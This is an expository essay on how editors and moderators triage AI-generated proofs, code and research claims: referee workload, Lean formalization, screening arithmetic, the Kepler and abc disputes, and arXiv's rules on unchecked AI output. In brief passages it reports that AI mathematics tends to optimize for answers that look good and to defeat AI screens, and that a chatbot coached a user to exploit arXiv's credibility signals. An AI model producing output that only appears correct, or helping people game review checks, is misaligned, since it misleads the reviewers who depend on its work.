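# Deciding which AI-generated proofs, code and research claims to check when checkers are scarce

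## What triage decides when checking is scarce

Triage, in research and software, means deciding which contributions get scarce checking time, in what order, and which get none. Journal editors triage submissions, and the volunteers who maintain open-source programs triage proposed code changes. The practice is old, but AI systems now produce proofs, programs and research claims faster than anyone can check them, so more of what arrives gets no competent reader. Editors and maintainers have to divide up their checking capacity, which is the hours of competent checking, by people or machines, available in a given period. If they divide it badly, they accept more wrong work (false acceptances) or reject more correct work (false rejections).

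### How mathematicians check a proof

A mathematician with a new theorem usually posts the paper publicly as a preprint before any journal has refereed it. Most mathematics preprints go to arXiv, a server that opened in 1991 and does not certify that papers are correct. The author also submits the paper to a journal, where an editor may reject it without asking for a full report (a desk rejection) or send it to a referee (also called a reviewer), an expert who reads it and advises the editor. Fukui (2026) notes in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that *Nature* made referee reports compulsory for every paper only in 1973.

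Mathematics referees check less than outsiders tend to assume. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with editors of mathematics journals, who said that refereeing a paper took them eight to ten hours on average. One said that fifty hours was not unusual, and another remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. Reported times in other disciplines range from two to six hours. Because refereeing is so much work, most mathematics journals ask for only one report. Referees usually don't go through a proof line by line. They look for the few places where the argument could fail, read those closely, and trust authors with a good record more. The editors all held the author primarily responsible for correctness, and one said that refereeing "adds a bit of certainty".

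The other way to check a proof is by computer. People or AI systems write the proof in a program called a proof assistant, precisely enough for the program to check every step. Most recent work uses Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Trust in a Lean proof depends on Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that accepts or rejects each step. Authors save labour by citing Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

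Formalization, which means rewriting a statement or proof in the language of a proof assistant, used to be very slow. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and that November people checked a seventeen-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Work-years and elapsed days aren't directly comparable, but an editor can now ask for a formal proof in cases where the request would once have been absurd.

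### The five jobs of a referee

A referee answers several questions in a single report. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who tried to settle a number theory problem with AI's help, separates five of these questions and asks which ones a proof assistant can take over.

| Job | Question | What a proof assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Are the arguments free of gaps? | All of it |
| Fidelity | Does the paper prove what it claims to prove? | Part of it |
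| Significance | Is the result new, and does it matter? | Nothing |
| Understandability | Can other mathematicians read, check and use it? | Nothing |
| Credit | Who gets the jobs, grants and prizes? | Nothing |

Checking fidelity is the job that newcomers most easily overlook. For a formal proof, this involves checking that the formal statement means the same as the mathematical claim in words. A kernel can certify a valid proof of a different statement, perhaps because one definition is slightly off, so somebody who knows the subject has to compare the statement with the claim.

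Leading mathematics journals began to separate judging importance from checking correctness well before AI. Greiffenhagen (2023), in *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, dates the change to the early 2000s, when editors had many more papers than before and the same few experts to send them to. They started asking a senior mathematician for a "quick opinion" on importance alone, which one editor expects to take one to five minutes. Another referee, often a younger one, spends days on the proof only if that opinion is favourable. Editors ask about importance first because judging it takes less time. The expert who gives the quick opinion assumes for the moment that the proofs are correct, which is reasonable only while most serious submissions have correct proofs.

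### Why checking fell behind

*Even more on AI and math* describes a proof that took less expertise to produce than to read. The writer, a theoretical computer scientist, had posed an open problem in 2015 and never received a solution. Ryan O'Donnell, a colleague from outside the specialty, gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which ran for nearly an hour and returned a proof of more than seven pages. The writer works in exactly this area, but could not find the intuition behind the proof or keep all its notation in mind. Both the writer and O'Donnell asked the AI to look for faults, and it found none. Proving the theorem afresh seemed easier to the writer than following the AI's proof.

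Outside mathematics, *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured a similar gap between the cost of generating AI-written misinformation and the cost of checking it. An article by the model Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.38 US cents to generate and 17.89 cents to fact-check with an AI agent, about thirteen times as much. For two cheaper models, the ratio was above 100. Web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost, so these ratios should not be applied to proofs, but they show that automating the checking does not necessarily close the gap.

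*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains the divergence by arguing that more computing power and accumulated knowledge push down the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and scarce expertise push up the cost of verifying the result. Verification also has to be repeated. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to rely on it has to reconstruct it. Making generation even cheaper does little to help. If producing a candidate costs c and checking it costs t, a budget B covers B/(c + t) candidates, so when t is much larger than c, cutting c to zero barely increases that number. *NOVA* (2026), a formal model of AI-driven discovery, also finds that the capacity to verify limits the rate of discovery when verification is far more expensive than generation.

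### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

The mathematician Terence Tao describes this as a shift from proof scarcity to proof abundance, and he explained his reasoning in a keynote at Stanford in spring 2026 (Tao, in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*). Solving a problem involves finding a proof, verifying it, and digesting it, by which he means understanding the main ideas, how they connect to earlier results and what they make possible next. Until about 2025, all three were about equally hard. Someone who spent months finding a proof had verified and digested much of it along the way, so mathematicians could safely reward the finding alone. AI has since made finding and verifying much faster, but digestion has not sped up at all.

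Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, extends the sequence to five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having the community accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. He expects work to pile up at each of the last four stages unless policy and culture change. Proofs will wait for verification, and verified proofs for a readable write-up. Well-written papers will overwhelm the volunteers who referee, and published results will be too numerous for anyone to work into definitive form. Formal proof mainly relieves the pile-up at verification, and may make the later ones worse by letting more proofs through.

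An early sign of the shortage of checkers appeared on a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. Its list of claimed solutions "pending assessment" had grown from one or two entries to nearly twenty by the time Terence Tao wrote about it in 2026. He blames incentives as well as volume, because the first person to post a solution gets the credit and others have to clean it up. People who post there now often admit they haven't had time to check the details themselves.

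### A backlog in numbers

The figures in the rest of this section are illustrative, with inputs chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose the journals in some field receive 60 papers a month, and each needs 10 hours of a referee's time, the top of the range that Greiffenhagen's editors gave for the average. The papers need 600 hours of refereeing a month, but the referees have only 400. They read 40 papers a month, so the backlog grows by 20. After a year it holds 240 papers, which would take all the referees six months to read.

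The pile grows each month by the number of papers submitted minus the number checked, so a small percentage change in either can change its growth a lot. If AI doubles submissions to 120 a month, the pile grows by 80 a month instead of 20, four times as fast. To keep up, the referees would have to cut the average check to 6 hours 40 minutes for 60 papers a month, or 3 hours 20 minutes for 120.

If every paper takes 10 hours, a third of them will go unread whatever order they are taken in, and triage decides which third. Taking papers in order of arrival is also a triage rule, and an odd one, because it gives the checkers' time to whoever submitted first.

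### What a screen can and cannot tell an editor

Editors facing such a pile will want a screen, meaning a quick test that sorts papers before anyone reads them properly. It might be an editor's glance or an AI referee, which is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads a proof in ordinary prose and reports errors. Suppose the screen passes 90% of correct papers and 10% of wrong ones. What a pass is worth depends on the base rate, the share of papers of that kind that turn out to be correct. Bayes's rule gives the answer. With base rate b, the chance that a paper is correct once it has passed is

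0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)).

Here are 1,000 papers from each of two very different piles.

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct papers | 20 | 600 |
| Wrong papers | 980 | 400 |
| Correct papers that pass | 18 | 540 |
| Wrong papers that pass | 98 | 40 |
| Share correct among passes | 18 of 116, about 16% | 540 of 580, about 93% |
| Share correct among failures | 2 of 884, about 0.2% | 60 of 420, about 14% |

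In the 2% pile, passing the screen is not enough reason to believe a paper, since five out of six that pass are wrong. The screen still saves time there. Fully checking every paper would take 10,000 hours, while fully checking only the 116 that pass would take 1,160 hours and find 18 of the 20 correct papers. In the 60% pile, the main problem is with the papers that fail, because one in seven of them is correct. An editor who rejected every failure unread would lose two correct papers from the 2% pile and 60 from the 60% pile.

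Reviewers already reason from base rates. In 2026 Fukui sent a number theory journal a long paper claiming to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers, a well-known open problem. The reviewer declined to look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle mistake and that few number theorists would agree to look for it. The reviewer advised Fukui to formalize the argument in Lean and publish the result before submitting anywhere. Fukui spent months doing so with AI coding agents and found that the manuscript had no proof of one step on which everything depended. The reviewer was right about the paper but, as Fukui says, had predicted an error without finding one. An author with a correct proof would have received the same letter. The advice makes the refusal defensible because it gave such an author a way out of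 the 2% pile, though the author would have to do the work.

### Which item to check first

A screen gives each paper a probability, but an editor also needs to know what a mistake would cost and how long the check will take. Let p be the chance that the work is right, V the loss from rejecting right work, L the loss from accepting wrong work, and h the hours a full check needs. An editor who does not check still has to accept or reject. Accepting loses (1−p)L on average, rejecting loses pV, and a sensible editor picks whichever is smaller. A perfect check removes that remaining loss, so the check gains

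min(pV, (1−p)L).

Dividing the gain by h gives the gain per hour, and the editor starts with the paper where this is highest. For example, three papers might each have V = 100, L = 100 (the units do not matter) and h = 10.

| Paper | p | Loss if rejected, pV | Loss if accepted, (1−p)L | Gain from a check | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine extension of a known theorem by a careful expert | 0.98 | 98 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
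| AI-written proof of a moderately hard open problem | 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Claimed proof of a problem with a long record of failed attempts | 0.02 | 2 | 98 | 2 | 0.2 |

The near-certain paper and the near-hopeless one tie for last, because 98 times in 100 a check would only confirm what the editor would have decided without it. Checking the paper with even odds is worth 25 times as much per hour, because the verdict would change the decision half the time.

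Checking a claim is most valuable when accepting it unchecked and rejecting it unchecked have the same expected loss. This happens when the claim's probability of being right is p = L/(V + L), where L is the loss from a false acceptance and V is the loss from a false rejection. That probability is 0.5 only when L and V are equal. If a false acceptance does four times the damage of a false rejection, as it might with a lemma that many later papers will build on, checking is most valuable at p = 0.8, so papers that are probably right deserve the closest reading.

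The time a check takes matters as much as the stakes. If the long-shot paper comes with a Lean file that cuts the check from ten hours to fifteen minutes, the gain per hour rises from 0.2 to 8, and the paper moves to the front of the queue. Tao followed the same logic in a project that asked 22 million small questions about which laws of algebra imply which others. Traditional automated provers, which are far cheaper to run than modern AI, settled about 95% of them. Other methods brought the total to 99%, and people worked on a holdout set of about a hundred. Tao says frontier models could now answer nearly all of the questions, but would take half an hour on each, or 11 million hours of machine time in total.

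When the screen and the rule are combined, a paper from the 2% pile becomes more worth checking if it passes the screen, because its gain rises from 2 to about 16. Passing has the opposite effect in the 60% pile, where the gain falls from 40 to about 7. A paper from that pile that fails the screen has a gain of about 14. An editor with an hour to spare for the 60% pile should therefore use it to check a paper that failed, although most editors would probably be inclined to read the ones that passed.

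### What the arithmetic leaves out

Real checks make mistakes, so *NOVA* gives its verifier a false-positive rate as well as a true-positive rate. Suppose the full check errs 10% of the time in each direction. Its errors then lose 10 units on average, whatever p is. The gain on the even paper drops from 50 to 40. For the two extreme papers, even a perfect check gained only 2 units, so the editor would do better to ignore the verdict, and the check is worth nothing. Imperfect checking therefore strengthens the case for leaving both extremes unchecked. This calculation assumes that somebody knows p, V and L, which in practice are guesses. People often use an author's reputation to estimate p, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

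A more serious problem for screens is that authors adapt to them. The 90% and 10% rates describe papers whose authors had not seen the screen. An author who can run the same AI referee at home can revise until the paper passes, without making the proof any more correct. If such revision lets half of the wrong papers pass, a paper from the 2% pile that passes has a 3.5% chance of being correct instead of 16%. Tao expects AI-written mathematics to be especially prone to this, because the systems optimize for answers that look good. He would let journals use automatic filters, but only as an extra layer. An AI rewrite can also mislead human readers by smoothing away awkward passages, which in a human proof often show where the author struggled and where a referee should slow down.

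The rule also counts only the sorting of right from wrong, and gives no value to understanding the work. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding is the main purpose of academic mathematics and cannot be separated from usefulness. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects practical value from the several hundred papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 if human mathematicians come to understand the ideas in them. Tao would bar from publication any result, formally verified or not, whose authors cannot show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

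The seven-page proof from ChatGPT shows that the rule can give valuable work a low rank. Its reader already believed the proof was correct, so the rule would have put checking it near the bottom of the list. The reader worked on the problem anyway, fell behind on other duties, and found a two-page proof of a slightly stronger theorem.

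## Kepler and abc: two proofs refereeing did not settle

Mathematicians struggled to get difficult proofs checked long before AI wrote any. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture relied on enormous computer calculations, and referees could not finish checking it. A formal proof later confirmed the result. Shinichi Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture passed refereeing and appeared in a journal, but mathematicians still disagree about whether they contain a proof.

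### Kepler: more than the referees could check

Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of space. In 1998 Hales announced a proof he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. According to Fukui, it consists of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation.

The written part of the Kepler proof reduces a question about infinitely many arrangements of balls to a long but finite list of cases, which computers check. Some programs list the networks that could describe how the balls touch in a counterexample. Others eliminate those networks by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest value a quantity can take under linear constraints. A third group proves the inequalities the argument depends on. A referee could read every page and still miss a programming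 mistake that let a counterexample through.

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave the paper to a panel of twelve referees instead of the usual one. They ran a seminar on it and worked for about four years. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, then told Hales that the panel had not been able to certify the proof and never would, because the referees had run out of energy. They reported being "99% certain" that it was correct, but they could not check all the computations. By MacPherson's account, the 99% figure came from spot checks of many individual statements. Some of these checks took weeks, and every statement tested had held up.

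The *Annals* published the main paper in 2005, and the full proof followed in 2006. The journal's editors also issued a statement on computer-assisted proofs, which *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) cites. Under that policy, referees check the human part as usual. For the computer part, they look at how the authors guarded against error and need not read the code line by line.

In January 2003, with the review stalled, Hales had announced Flyspeck, a project to write out the whole proof for a computer to check. (The name expands FPK, for Formal Proof of Kepler.) After a conference in Hanoi in 2009, it grew into a large international collaboration. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes splitting the work among three proof assistants: HOL Light for the text, Coq for the inequalities, and Isabelle for the networks and linear programs. The finished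 version needed only HOL Light and Isabelle. The team completed it in August 2014, and the official account, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), has 22 authors. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours.

Hales and his colleagues substantially rewrote the text of the 1998 proof to suit the proof assistants, so Flyspeck did not check the original line by line. Their 2009 revision lists errors in the published original, none of which overturned the theorem. The referees were right to be confident in the result, but they had let mistakes in the text through.

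Flyspeck took about 20 work-years over eleven years. At 1,800 hours per work-year, that is about 36,000 hours, enough for 3,600 ordinary referee reports at ten hours each. The gain-per-hour rule from the previous section would never have justified it. With the same stakes of 100 units either way, a perfect check of a paper that is 99% likely to be right gains 1 unit. Over 36,000 hours, the gain per hour is 180,000 times smaller than for a ten-hour check of a paper with even odds. A journal with a queue could not have justified spending its referees' time that way. The author and his collaborators did the work instead, and they also built up formal geometry and measure theory that other projects could use.

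### abc: published and still in dispute

The abc conjecture, which dates from 1985, concerns positive whole numbers that satisfy a + b = c and have no common factor. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c, but in 3 + 125 = 128 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is only 30. The conjecture limits how many strong exceptions exist. *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012) states it as follows: for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples satisfy c > d^(1+ε).

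Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, released four papers in August 2012 that derive the conjecture from his inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. They fill about 720 journal pages, introduce a great deal of new terminology and build on years of his earlier work. According to Project LANA (2026), a team trying to check the theory with Lean, mathematicians around Mochizuki ran seminars and wrote surveys, but many outside experts could not work out which steps they would need to check. O'Neil argued in November 2012 that authors have a duty to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to try to understand them. For several years, the main problem was that few people had both the background and the time to judge the papers.

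### The step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12

The dispute since 2018 has centred on one step in the third paper. Its purpose is to bound the height of an elliptic curve, which roughly measures how complicated the numbers in the curve's equation are. Such a bound would imply the abc conjecture. Suppose that multiplying the height h by some whole number N, at least 2, changes it by no more than a small error C. Then

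N·h ≤ h + C, and therefore h ≤ C/(N − 1),

so the height cannot be large. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives essentially this sketch of his own strategy.

Establishing the first inequality is the hard part. Mochizuki takes two copies of a number system and links them so that x^N in one copy corresponds to x in the other. The link preserves multiplication, because (xy)^N = x^N·y^N, but not addition. Theorem 3.11 describes an object from the first copy in terms that also make sense in the second. The description is deliberately loose, so it yields a range of possible sizes. Corollary 3.12 concludes that the actual size of an object in the second copy is at most the top of that range.

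If a calculation shows that a rod is between 9 and 11 centimetres long, then the rod is at most 11 centimetres long, provided the calculation was about that rod. Mochizuki's critics deny that he has shown the equivalent for his object, namely that its actual size must lie in the calculated range.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent several days in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They concluded that the corollary does not follow. The theory measures sizes on copies of the real number line, which Scholze and Stix drew as a loop in their report. One route round the loop multiplies sizes by the average of 1², 2², …, n², while the other leaves them unchanged. Here n depends on a prime chosen at the start, and for n = 50 the average is 858.5. Allowing for such a factor would make the final inequality too weak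 to prove abc. Scholze and Stix thought no small modification could rescue the strategy.

Mochizuki agrees that the two routes give different answers, but he denies that his proof uses this loop. He replied that Scholze and Stix had merged objects that the theory keeps separate. For example, the link between the two copies becomes the absurd equation x^N = x if a reader treats them as one, but it is a harmless correspondence if they stay separate. In *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory* (2021), he calls his critics the "redundant copies school". Keeping the copies separate avoids the contradiction, but it does not prove the inequality. The two sides of the inequality are ordinary real numbers, so the argument must compare them on a single number line, and the critics say that Mochizuki never justified that comparison.

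Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, disagrees with both sides. He argues that arithmetic does have the many distinct versions the theory needs, but that the theorem Mochizuki relies on gives no way to exhibit them. He offers his own theory to fill the gap, but other mathematicians have criticized that theory too.

While the dispute continued, the papers were under review at *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*. Mochizuki's institute publishes the journal, and he is its chief editor. A special committee that excluded him, led by Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa, accepted the papers in 2020, and the journal published them in 2021. Excluding him addressed the most obvious conflict of interest, but the decision was still not independent of his institute. Neither side changed its view. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami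 offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper demonstrating an essential defect in the theory.

### Attempts to formalize the argument

Project LANA began preparing in autumn 2023 and now has slightly more than ten members. Two of its five core members, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, had already led a major Lean project. Another, Hoshi, took part in the 2018 discussions on Mochizuki's side, and Kawakami has supported the project financially. These ties would matter more if the team had declared the proof correct, but it has not.

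Between February 2025 and February 2026 the Project LANA team held five intensive meetings, mostly on the step to Corollary 3.12. The members kept getting stuck at what they called "the wall", and at the last meeting, in San Diego, they identified exactly where it was. Mochizuki's argument calculates the size of one object in two ways, directly and through the procedure of Theorem 3.11. The second calculation depends on a choice of auxiliary data, and the proof requires that at least one choice makes the two results agree. The team wrote this requirement as an equation in its interim report of July 2026. It regards the equation as "not manifestly false" but has not proved it.

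That finding partly supports each side. The team agrees with Scholze and Stix that something is missing between the theorem and the corollary, and that repairing their loop would ruin the inequality, but it agrees with Mochizuki that the intended argument does not go through the loop. It also found that one of the properties he relies on, that two objects are "linked", is trivial if it only means that they have the same structure, because all objects of that type do. Many members think the original paper contains no proof that anyone could formalize, but the team could not fully agree even on that.

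Mochizuki started his own Lean effort and discussed the idea publicly in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025). He values Lean mainly as a means of communication, since he considers the logic of the disputed step simple and already correct. In April 2026 he divided the work into five stages and said his group was early in the first. The group's code was still a skeleton that assumed many statements without proving them.

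The skeleton does not yet cover all of the disputed step. Mochizuki split the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in two by inserting an intermediate result, "3.11.5", which does not appear under that name in the published papers. His group had written skeletal code for the second half and was still working on the first. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, but someone still has to prove the assumptions. If the disputed claim is one of them, the code will compile even if the claim is false.

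Another proof may settle the abc conjecture first. On 7 December 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague had proved it and many other results with the AI model Claude. Raw Story's *The world will never be the same* (2026) reports that he released the formal statements with placeholders in place of the proofs, and promised the proofs soon. A checked proof would show that the conjecture is true, but not whether Mochizuki had proved it in 2012.

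### Wiles, Perelman and Voevodsky

Refereeing worked well for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles announced it in June 1993, and questions from a referee, Nick Katz, exposed a gap that took Wiles and Richard Taylor about a year to repair. Their two papers appeared in May 1995. The proof got attention that few papers get, because it was the most celebrated result in decades and the best experts wanted to read it. The repaired argument has since passed the stricter test of formal proof. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, Anthropic's formal proof follows a 1995 exposition of the work of Wiles and Taylor.

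Grigori Perelman never submitted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, to a journal. He only posted three preprints, in 2002 and 2003. Several teams spent years writing long accounts that checked his arguments and filled in details, and the community accepted the proof on the strength of their work. They spent far more time than an editor could have asked of a referee, which was possible because they could follow his ideas and complete the steps he had left brief.

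Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, had the opposite problem, because readers checked his work too little. Years after publishing one of his important papers, he found that a key lemma in it was wrong. Another well-known paper, which he wrote with Mikhail Kapranov in 1989, claimed a false result. Carlos Simpson posted an argument against that result in 1998, but Voevodsky remained sure of it until 2013. He concluded that mathematicians rarely check a difficult technical argument in detail when they trust its author, and he spent his last years on foundations for machine-checked mathematics. Andrew Granville, a number theorist quoted in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, suspects that other well-known and closely studied proofs also have problems.

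### How much is known about refereeing

It is hard to say how typical Voevodsky's experience was, because there is little research on mathematical refereeing. Greiffenhagen's interviews with editors are the most detailed evidence. They show what editors expect of referees and how editors think referees work, but editors see only the finished report, not how the referee read the proof. The interviews cannot show how many errors referees miss when they look for weak points.

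Melvyn Nathanson, a number theorist, was much harsher in an opinion article for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. He thought most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed, because the supposed referee reads the introduction and the theorems, glances at the proofs and recommends publication. He wrote from experience and did not collect data, so "most" is his impression.

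Joseph Grcar studied the question using published corrections. According to Fukui's summary, he found that mathematics is not notably freer of error than other fields, yet its journals publish very few corrections. But corrections are a poor measure of error because they include only the mistakes that somebody found, reported and persuaded a journal to correct. Voevodsky's false theorem would have gone uncounted for more than twenty years. A low correction rate could mean that authors make few mistakes, that readers miss them or that journals are reluctant to print corrections.

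Benedikt Löwe has shown that measuring agreement between referees cannot establish whether they judge correctness reliably, since two referees who both skip the same difficult lemma will agree. A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would be to plant known errors in manuscripts and count how many the referees find.

### When more hours would have helped

Of the two main cases, Kepler is closer to a simple shortage of checking capacity. Hales and his referees agreed on what remained to be checked, but the referees could not check it in the time they were willing to give. More referees would have helped with the text, but the computations needed a different method. Once the Flyspeck team had the tools, it could divide the work among many people and machines and finish it.

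At first, the abc proof also got too little checking time, but that explains the dispute less well after 2018. By then Scholze and Stix had read the critical step closely and discussed it with Mochizuki for days, and the two sides had reached opposite conclusions. Project LANA's years of work have narrowed a vague quarrel about what readers had failed to understand to a question about one equation, but more reading will not necessarily answer it. A complete formal proof of Corollary 3.12 from definitions that both sides accept would end the dispute in Mochizuki's favour, and a proof that no choice of data can satisfy the equation would show that the argument fails as LANA understands it. An unfinished formalization does neither, since the people writing it may not have found the proof yet. An editor would therefore gain little from a third or fourth ordinary referee, who would probably just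 join one of the camps.

Voevodsky's errors went unnoticed for a different reason. Many experts could have found them, but they trusted him and spent their time elsewhere. The gain-per-hour rule would have encouraged them to do so. Suppose readers think a respected author's paper is 99% likely to be correct when the true figure is 90%. If accepting a wrong paper does 100 units of harm, they will value a perfect check at 1 unit when it is worth 10. They are also unlikely to discover their mistake, since they do not check such papers. An editor could correct for this by sending a few randomly chosen papers by trusted authors for a full check.

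Authors can also ask for the check themselves. In December 2020 Scholze, who could have relied on his reputation as a Fields medalist, told the Lean community that he was unsure of one of his central theorems and challenged them to verify it. Commelin, Topaz and others finished the formal proof in July 2022.

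## arXiv and editors' desks: judging by cheap signs

Experts spent years checking the Kepler and abc proofs, but most submissions get a few minutes before someone decides whether they deserve more. An editor makes that decision at a journal, perhaps after getting a colleague's quick opinion, and a volunteer moderator makes it at arXiv. Moderators have an advanced degree in the field and check that a paper is in the right category and looks like serious research. They don't give authors feedback. In 2023 arXiv had 205 moderators for about 17,000 submissions a month, an average of 83 each. With the same number of moderators, the average would have been 197 in September 2026.

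Nobody can check a difficult argument in minutes, so editors and moderators rely on signs, which are features of a paper or its author that are quick to spot and have tended to accompany good or bad work.

### Ten signs of a wrong proof

Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, a blog post from January 2008, is a well-known list of such signs. Several people had asked him about a preprint that claimed a fast method for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. He answered that reading all such papers would leave him no time for anything else, and that this one did not seem plausible enough to read. Three readers of his blog thought the preprint looked good, but its proof had a bug and the author withdrew it.

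Aaronson asked how to decide "in ten minutes or less" whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He admitted that the author's identity plays some part, but he confined his list of warning signs to the text. He guessed that checking whether a paper was typeset in TeX, the program mathematicians use, would catch at least 60% of wrong claims of a breakthrough. He also distrusted papers that spend pages on textbook definitions, dwell on philosophical implications or ignore earlier work. Another bad sign is a paper that claims a proof in its abstract but only a method that "seems to work" in its conclusion.

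Two of the signs are closer to refutations. The first is that a proof conflicts with a theorem showing that its approach cannot work. Aaronson once spent four months proving such a theorem, and he later used it to reject a paper or two without reading them. The second is that the same argument would also prove something false. This often happens in work on 3SAT, which asks whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. Some supposed proofs that 3SAT is hard would also apply to 2SAT, which has two variables per condition and a known fast solution.

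Aaronson's last sign is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. If standard methods were enough for a famous problem, somebody would probably have solved it already. He called this the hardest sign to apply but often the decisive one. A commenter objected that a celebrated, correct paper giving a fast test for whether a number is prime showed this sign and two others. Aaronson disagreed, because he had seen a big new idea in the paper and a reason why nobody had tried it before. So two informed readers disagreed about whether the sign was present, even though both knew the paper was right.

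### When good prose stopped meaning good work

arXiv's moderators have always looked for evidence that an author belongs to a research community. Paul Ginsparg, who founded the server, told Singh (2025) that its filter was less peer review than "career review". A moderator who knew a field's people and its recurring arguments could usually tell at a glance whether the author knew them too. An author who announced that Einstein was wrong, and showed no grasp of why that was unlikely, stood out.

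Ginsparg's son showed him how easily a chatbot could imitate such knowledge. The son asked one how to publicize a new theory of the universe, but didn't supply a theory. In under five minutes, the chatbot wrote an abstract and a complete paper with figures and references, and explained how to submit the paper to arXiv. It also recommended registering with an institutional email address, because arXiv treated affiliation as a mark of credibility.

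Individual paragraphs of such a paper can look fine. Only by following the logic does a reader find that whole steps are missing, or that the conclusion never returns to the grand claims of the introduction. Ginsparg suspects that reviewers have always unconsciously taken good prose as a sign of good work, and that with AI "that signal could be inverted". Moderators at the engineering preprint server engrXiv (2025) also received papers coherent enough to "pass a casual glance", and ended up declining roughly half of all submissions.

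Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe the first impression, or "smell", that experienced mathematicians get of a proof before they check any step. This impression used to be informative because authors with good intuition mostly made fixable errors, while those without it left enough superficial faults to arouse suspicion. An AI proof can look flawless and still depend on a blunder that no trained mathematician would make, such as assuming that all odd numbers are prime.

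Klowden and Tao call another kind of AI proof "odorless". Such a proof resembles a well-written human one, may be entirely correct and may even pass formal verification, but it gives the reader little idea of why the theorem holds or where else the method might work. The ChatGPT proof whose reader could not find the intuition behind it was rather like this. The reader believed it was correct, but an editor who applied Aaronson's list would have marked it down for going straight into technicalities without a new idea.

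### arXiv's rules on unchecked AI output

arXiv's first response was to pass some of the checking to other people. In October 2025, as The Decoder reported, it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Since 21 January 2026, according to Jones (2026), first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. An email address from a reputable institution had previously been enough. An endorser does not have to read the paper closely, but should refuse anyone who lacks the basic facts of the subject.

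In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. After the ban, they may post only papers that a reputable refereed venue has accepted. The penalty applies when a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors didn't check the output. Dietterich's examples, quoted by 404 Media, include a reference to a paper that does not exist and leftover text from the model, such as an offer to revise a summary or an instruction to fill in a table with the real numbers. Researchers may still use AI for drafting, editing and analysis, according to The Next Web.

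arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave a milder account of what follows the ban when he spoke to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Authors can apply for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv asks for refereed work "in a number of cases", depending on the offence. It typically drops the requirement after three such papers. A detection program looks for suspect submissions, and readers can report any that it missed. The Next Web adds that a section chair must confirm each penalty and that authors can appeal.

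arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, but not people whose names somebody added without their consent. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find and discipline whoever posted it, though it may suspend that person as well.

An invented reference is a convenient sign because a moderator can confirm it in minutes. It proves that the authors were careless, but their result may still be correct. Dietterich argues that after such a lapse "we can't trust anything in the paper", which is a sensible rule for a moderator who cannot check the rest.

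Authors can also easily remove this sign. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools and found that the tools almost never invent a reference, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify the citations. They sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it does not support, and a moderator would have to read the cited paper to notice. Sigurðsson expects any detection tool to be useful only briefly, because AI improves and authors adapt.

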